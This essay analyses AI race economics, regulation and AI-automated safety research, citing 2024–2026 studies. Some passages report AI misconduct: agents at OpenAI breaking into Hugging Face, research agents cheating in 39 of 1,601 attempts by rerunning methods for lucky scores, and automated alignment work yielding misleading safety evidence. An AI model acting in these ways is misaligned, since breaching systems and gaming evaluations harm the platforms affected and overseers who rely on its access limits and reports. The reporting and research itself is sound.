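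The risk also depends on how far apart the rivals are. It is greatest when a hostile state is behind but still close enough to win by neglecting safety. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can be somewhat more cautious. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, supports the idea that falling behind encourages recklessness, though its players had far less at stake than a government does.

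Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how much of a safety gain three competing AI companies would cancel by racing faster. In the baseline, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research produced knowledge 25% faster, that chance would fall to 63% if the companies kept the same speed. But they respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. The 18 months and the 75% come from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the results are an illustration of partial offsetting rather than an empirical estimate of its size.

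### Waiting to learn

Developers and governments often don't know how dangerous a technology is, which can be a reason to wait. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may have disastrous uses. In their example, there is a 20% chance that such uses exist. If they do, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and each sector that has adopted the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back to the old one. The yearly damage ranges across sectors from one to five times the sector's output.

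Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The initial 20% probability falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, then in the others as confidence grows. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6% and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8%.

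Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power. At a discount rate of 4%, a loss of $1 a year that grows by 2.6% a year is worth $71 today, and one that grows by 3.8% is worth $500. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up relatively little. The result applies to the later stages of adoption, since under the model's formula the faster technology should enter its first sectors in about year 9, compared with year 18 for the slower one. Where the damage is smaller than the sector's output, the result reverses and faster growth calls for more adoption.

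In this model the old technology is safe, so the only loss from waiting is output. The model therefore leaves out the danger of staying longer in a risky state, which is the basis of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed. A rough calculation can weigh that danger against the benefit of waiting to learn. Suppose that using a technology with a hidden fatal flaw means extinction, and that waiting reveals the flaw at the same rate as in the example. The first year of waiting then cuts the risk of extinction from the new technology by about one percentage point, the twentieth by about 0.4 and the forty-sixth by about 0.1. If existing technologies carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year that the new one would end, waiting improves the odds of survival for about 46 years. At 0.5% a year it does so for about 14 years, and at 1% it doesn't improve them at all.

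All of this assumes that society can learn about the danger without using the technology. Monitoring laboratories or testing AI systems before release may make that possible. But some dangers show up only in wide use, and in those cases society learns nothing by waiting, while the existing risks continue. Acemoglu and Lensman leave learning through use to future work, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024) lists how to regulate when society learns this way among its open questions.

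### When only the developer learns

A regulator often knows less than the company it regulates. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a developer that learns privately as it works and always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would at the same level of confidence. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will discover, how fast, or whether it will discover anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case.

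They propose charging the developer a fixed fee to take part, leaving research untaxed up to a limit, and requiring it to stop there. Below the limit, the developer responds fully to bad news, and if it becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The limit deals with what they call weak optimism, where a developer that sees no disaster month after month becomes just confident enough each time to continue, although a regulator with the same information would stop. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research doesn't prevent this, and the possible harm to the regulator has no upper bound.

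The hard limit also caps activity, as in the first example, so better safety technology lowers the risk once a developer has reached the limit. A regulator who learns can move the limit, but Koh and Sanguanmoo find that it should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change. If the regulator raises the limit whenever developers report safer methods, offsetting behaviour returns.

### Pausing early or late

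Waiting is also useful if people make the technology safer in the meantime. In Gan's model, each month of safety research lowers all later danger by about 8%. A month's pause therefore reduces cumulative risk, X, if 8% of the danger still ahead is more than the danger of keeping existing AI in use for another month. His baseline parameters imply the following effects for a one-month pause.

| When the pause comes | Risk added during the pause | Later risk removed | Change in X |
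|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.002 | 0.114 | −0.112 |
| Month 15, halfway up the capability range | 0.051 | 0.086 | −0.035 |
| Month 17, 70% of the way up | 0.138 | 0.062 | +0.076 |

An early pause is worth far more than a late one because the AI in use is still fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead. By month 17, holding a very capable system in place is itself dangerous. The 8% is an assumption Gan chose so that a year's pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's guess for a strict safety regime.

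Racing can also make safety research less productive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies replace their AI systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. Competition also draws people and computing power away from that work.

### Policies that change the choice

Funding safety research or sharing its results raises B. Liability, fines and compulsory insurance raise V, the part of the loss that the developer bears. There is evidence that V affects what developers do. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by about 35% after a legal change threatened to extend liability for them. The fall was also a loss to patients, since many of those implants would have helped them.

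Liability does much less to deter extinction risks, because no court would be left to award damages. Even in a smaller disaster, a company can lose only what it owns. A company worth $500 billion would consider only 5% of the loss from a $10 trillion disaster and, in the logarithmic example, accept 20 times the best level of risk. Penalties therefore have to apply to dangerous conduct and near misses, before a disaster happens.

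Other policies make winning the race less valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and his co-authors' model to study a promise by AI companies to share extremely large profits. Giving losers part of the prize has an effect similar to lowering enmity. In the first column of the earlier table, halving enmity lowers the risk for five teams from 80% to 60%. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a pact between rival states in which the laggard gives up a dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leadership are high, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

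A uniform tax on a new technology can slow its adoption but can't change which sectors adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that the most harmful uses may be highly profitable, as when social media companies make money from disinformation. They suggest barring the technology only from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. The European Union's AI Act takes a related approach by regulating high-risk uses more strictly. It also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI on a limited scale. A sandbox limits offsetting behaviour only if developers can't do the same work outside it.

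The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, works mainly through B. The companies agreed to internal controls, safety teams, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so it leaves the rewards for racing unchanged. If it led all three companies in Gan's model to raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would also race harder. A common limit on capability research, with no extra spending on safety, would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6% by lengthening the 18 months to 69.

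The advantage of a common limit shrinks if AI is less dangerous. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the limit lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The limit also has to cover every company to achieve its full benefit. If only one company slows to the agreed pace, its rivals slow down only slightly, and the world gets 27% of that benefit.

Supporting the more careful companies is a less reliable alternative. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers may not make the race safer unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors. A common limit removes the need to judge which companies are careful, but someone has to verify compliance, because a company that secretly breaks the limit gains the same head start as before.

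## When AI does the research

The growth models assume that people do the research, so a field can expand only as fast as universities train scientists for it, and established scientists rarely change subject, even for a large grant. AI systems that do research weaken both limits. A company can start a thousand copies of a model in an afternoon and put them to work on another subject the next day. It still needs enough computing power to run them, a way to carry out their experiments, and people who can judge the results.

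### From scientists to computing power

If AI agents can do everything a researcher does, they count as researchers in Jones's equation for new ideas, and the number of researchers grows with the supply of computer chips instead of the population. In the earlier example, a research force growing by 1% a year supports 2% growth in technology, so one growing by 20% a year would support 40%. If agents can do only part of the work, the speed of research is limited by how fast people can do the rest.

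AI agents are cheap to redirect. In an AI safety study by Anthropic, nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the cost of the models they trained. Myers estimated that it takes $4 million to shift one scientist's research. At $22 an hour, that would pay for about 21 agents working day and night for a year on any subject their instructions specified. But an hour of an agent's work may be worth far less than an hour of a good scientist's.

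People can still be better value than AI on larger projects. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The test was based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human volunteers had put in about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on the same task, and the two best achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Even the most economical model was better value than people only when the budget was below $3,300. That was in July 2026, and newer models may do better.

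When research is easy to redirect, whoever controls the models and chips benefits, whatever they want to research. A group that wants a new pathogen now has to recruit biologists who are willing to design one. If AI could do the work, the group would need only computing power and a model that doesn't refuse. A company that wants more protective research can also shift to it quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working weeks the company's researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September. The increase sped up after July, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

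OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that computing power is at least as scarce as colleagues.

### Fields that speed up unequally

Suppose a protective technology needs 10 years of human research and a dangerous one needs 12. If AI makes protective research three times as fast and dangerous research five times as fast, the protective technology arrives after 3.3 years and the dangerous one after 2.4, so the dangerous one now arrives first. The table compares this case with some others.

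| Speed-up (protective, dangerous) | Protective arrives | Dangerous arrives | First to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 12 years | Protective, by 2 years |
| ×3, ×3 | 3.3 years | 4.0 years | Protective, by 8 months |
| ×3, ×5 | 3.3 years | 2.4 years | Dangerous, by 11 months |
| ×3, ×5, and 2 of the 10 protective years are trials that AI can't shorten | 4.7 years | 2.4 years | Dangerous, by 27 months |
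| ×3, ×5, and people have already done 3 of the 10 protective years | 2.3 years | 2.4 years | Protective, by a few weeks |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result on neutral acceleration covers only the case where AI triples the speed of research on both the dangerous and the protective technology. Even then, the protective technology may come too late if AI doesn't also speed up production. Suppose that when people do all the research, they finish work on the protective technology two years before the danger arrives, and factories need one of those years to produce it. It is then ready a year early. If AI triples both research speeds, the two-year lead shrinks to eight months, but production still takes a year, so the protective technology is ready four months after the danger arrives.

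If research is the only thing that takes time, protection comes first as long as the speedup in dangerous research is less than 1.2 times the speedup in protective research. If it is larger, a funder could still put protection first by giving the protective field more computing power. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the field would need about 1.9 times as much of it to deliver protection within 2.4 years.

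Two years of trials make this far harder, because protective research would have to go 20 times as fast to arrive within 2.4 years. If regulators could cut the trials to six months without making them less reliable, research would only have to go 4.2 times as fast. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) similarly argues that people who expect AI to cure nearly all diseases tend to ignore drug trials, while people who point out the trials tend not to ask how to make them faster.

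The last row gives a reason to fund protective research before AI can do it, since the three years of early work make up for the slower speed-up later. Finishing that work matters less than covering the parts that AI will be slow to help with, such as building factories or recruiting volunteers for trials.

### Work that a computer can check

AI has so far helped most with work whose results a computer can check. Developers improve their models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easy when a program can tell whether code runs or an answer is correct. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that AI progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

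In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured AI progress for METR using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

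A longer time horizon doesn't always mean a proportional gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks does not account for the recent gains.

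METR also tested models on work that calls for judgement. When it asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

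Progress on real work inside AI companies is slower than the 27-hour figure suggests. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the time horizon at a stricter 80% success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast.

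Success also depends on the type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those for launching it, and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. Code is usually considered easy to check, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain these differences.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to estimate the combined effect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports their conclusion that AI development there, as measured by well-specified tests, is very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam also cites the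 economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

If AI development is the dangerous technology in the worked example and AI has made it 1.9 times as fast, protective research must become about 1.6 times as fast to keep its lead. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for AI safety research as a whole or for vaccines.

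*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that open-ended research lags behind. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

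The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second model repeated nearly all of these mistakes. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work, and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

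### Automated safety research

AI safety research includes both types of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the checkable type. They chose ten failures in small open models, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and comparing scores. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues held back one set of tests to see whether the improvements carried over.

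The best-scoring method did better than the untrained model on the withheld tests for all ten failures. For seven of them, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents outscored the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the AI method closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human ideas closed 20%, according to a summary by Anthropic. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

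The improvements may also have weakened other abilities. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them, and the check for lost ability was too imprecise to detect drops of that size. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours training an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. This raised the stronger model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. If this works for later models, each generation could help make the next one safer.

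Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960. If a person spent an hour checking each of the 150 methods, the checking would cost $22,500. Chen and colleagues reduce the checking people must do by having agents write up each method before seeing its results and having another AI compare the write-up with the code.

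Slow experiments are harder to get around. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took three days instead of half an hour, five agents would need 90 days rather than 15 hours to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Choosing what to research is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals where the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale and the researchers were highly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of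 the time, against an estimated 77% for another human and 50% for guessing. The margin of error is about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. Before the discussions and the filtering, the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time. This makes it hard to train a model to judge proposals, because there is no reliable answer to reward.

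*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how automated research could produce convincing but mistaken evidence that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. This would be worse than slow progress. In the worked example, the protective technology would seem to arrive on time but give no protection, and developers might release the dangerous technology sooner because they thought it was safe.

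### Early access for defenders

AI companies can also affect the order by deciding who uses a new model first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had a head start of about two months.

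How much they gained is unclear. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Better exploitation helps attackers most directly, since defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws. The review therefore gives a better reason to keep such a model from attackers than to expect large benefits from giving it to defenders.

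The length of the head start also matters. If defenders could remove 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they would remove 19% in two months and 52% in seven. A fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Hospitals and small companies that update their software slowly could therefore be worse off for a while.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. The Record reported that Britain's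 cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery.

The known effects so far are changes to schedules. Both companies now plan to adopt the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and three days before the announcement the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch. It is too early to know whether others will switch in time. The two companies made their discoveries separately, so a third developer could probably do the same, and secrecy may not last long. Switching also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and may be able to read later.

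### Protective applications of AI

Companies can help defenders before a dangerous capability appears. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought proposed speeding up applications of AI that reduce existential risk. Some, such as forecasting tools, would improve judgement. Others would help rivals negotiate agreements and verify compliance. Still others, such as disease surveillance and automated safety research, would address one danger directly. Funders could pay for the data needed to train these tools, build software around existing models, or reserve computing power for the tools.

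Most of these tools will probably exist eventually, because general progress in AI makes them easier to build. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small speed-up could still matter if it means a protective capability arrives before a dangerous one. Suppose a tool would halve a hazard rate of 1% a year. Having it six months sooner would lower cumulative risk by 0.25 percentage points, which would be well worth a few million dollars if the tool works.

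The main doubt is whether it would work. Models have improved least at open-ended tasks with slow feedback, such as forecasting wars and judging treaties. Automated searches for software flaws or dangerous DNA sequences are easier to check, so funders could expect results there sooner. The hardest tools to build might still be worth more, since a verification system that let rival states trust an agreement would reduce several dangers at once.

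Governments also have to use the tools. A forecast that arrives in minutes saves little time if ministers take a year to act on it. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its capabilities do. They favour a broad set of defences and consider society's resilience the most neglected. Much of the work of building resilience, such as rehearsing for an outbreak or keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack, needs little new technology.

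Some of the tools could also increase the danger. A negotiation assistant that could help two countries avoid a war could also help a small group plan a coup. A profitable forecasting product would attract investment that also speeds up AI in general. A funder could limit these effects by building on existing models and giving the most sensitive tools only to public health agencies or treaty inspectors.
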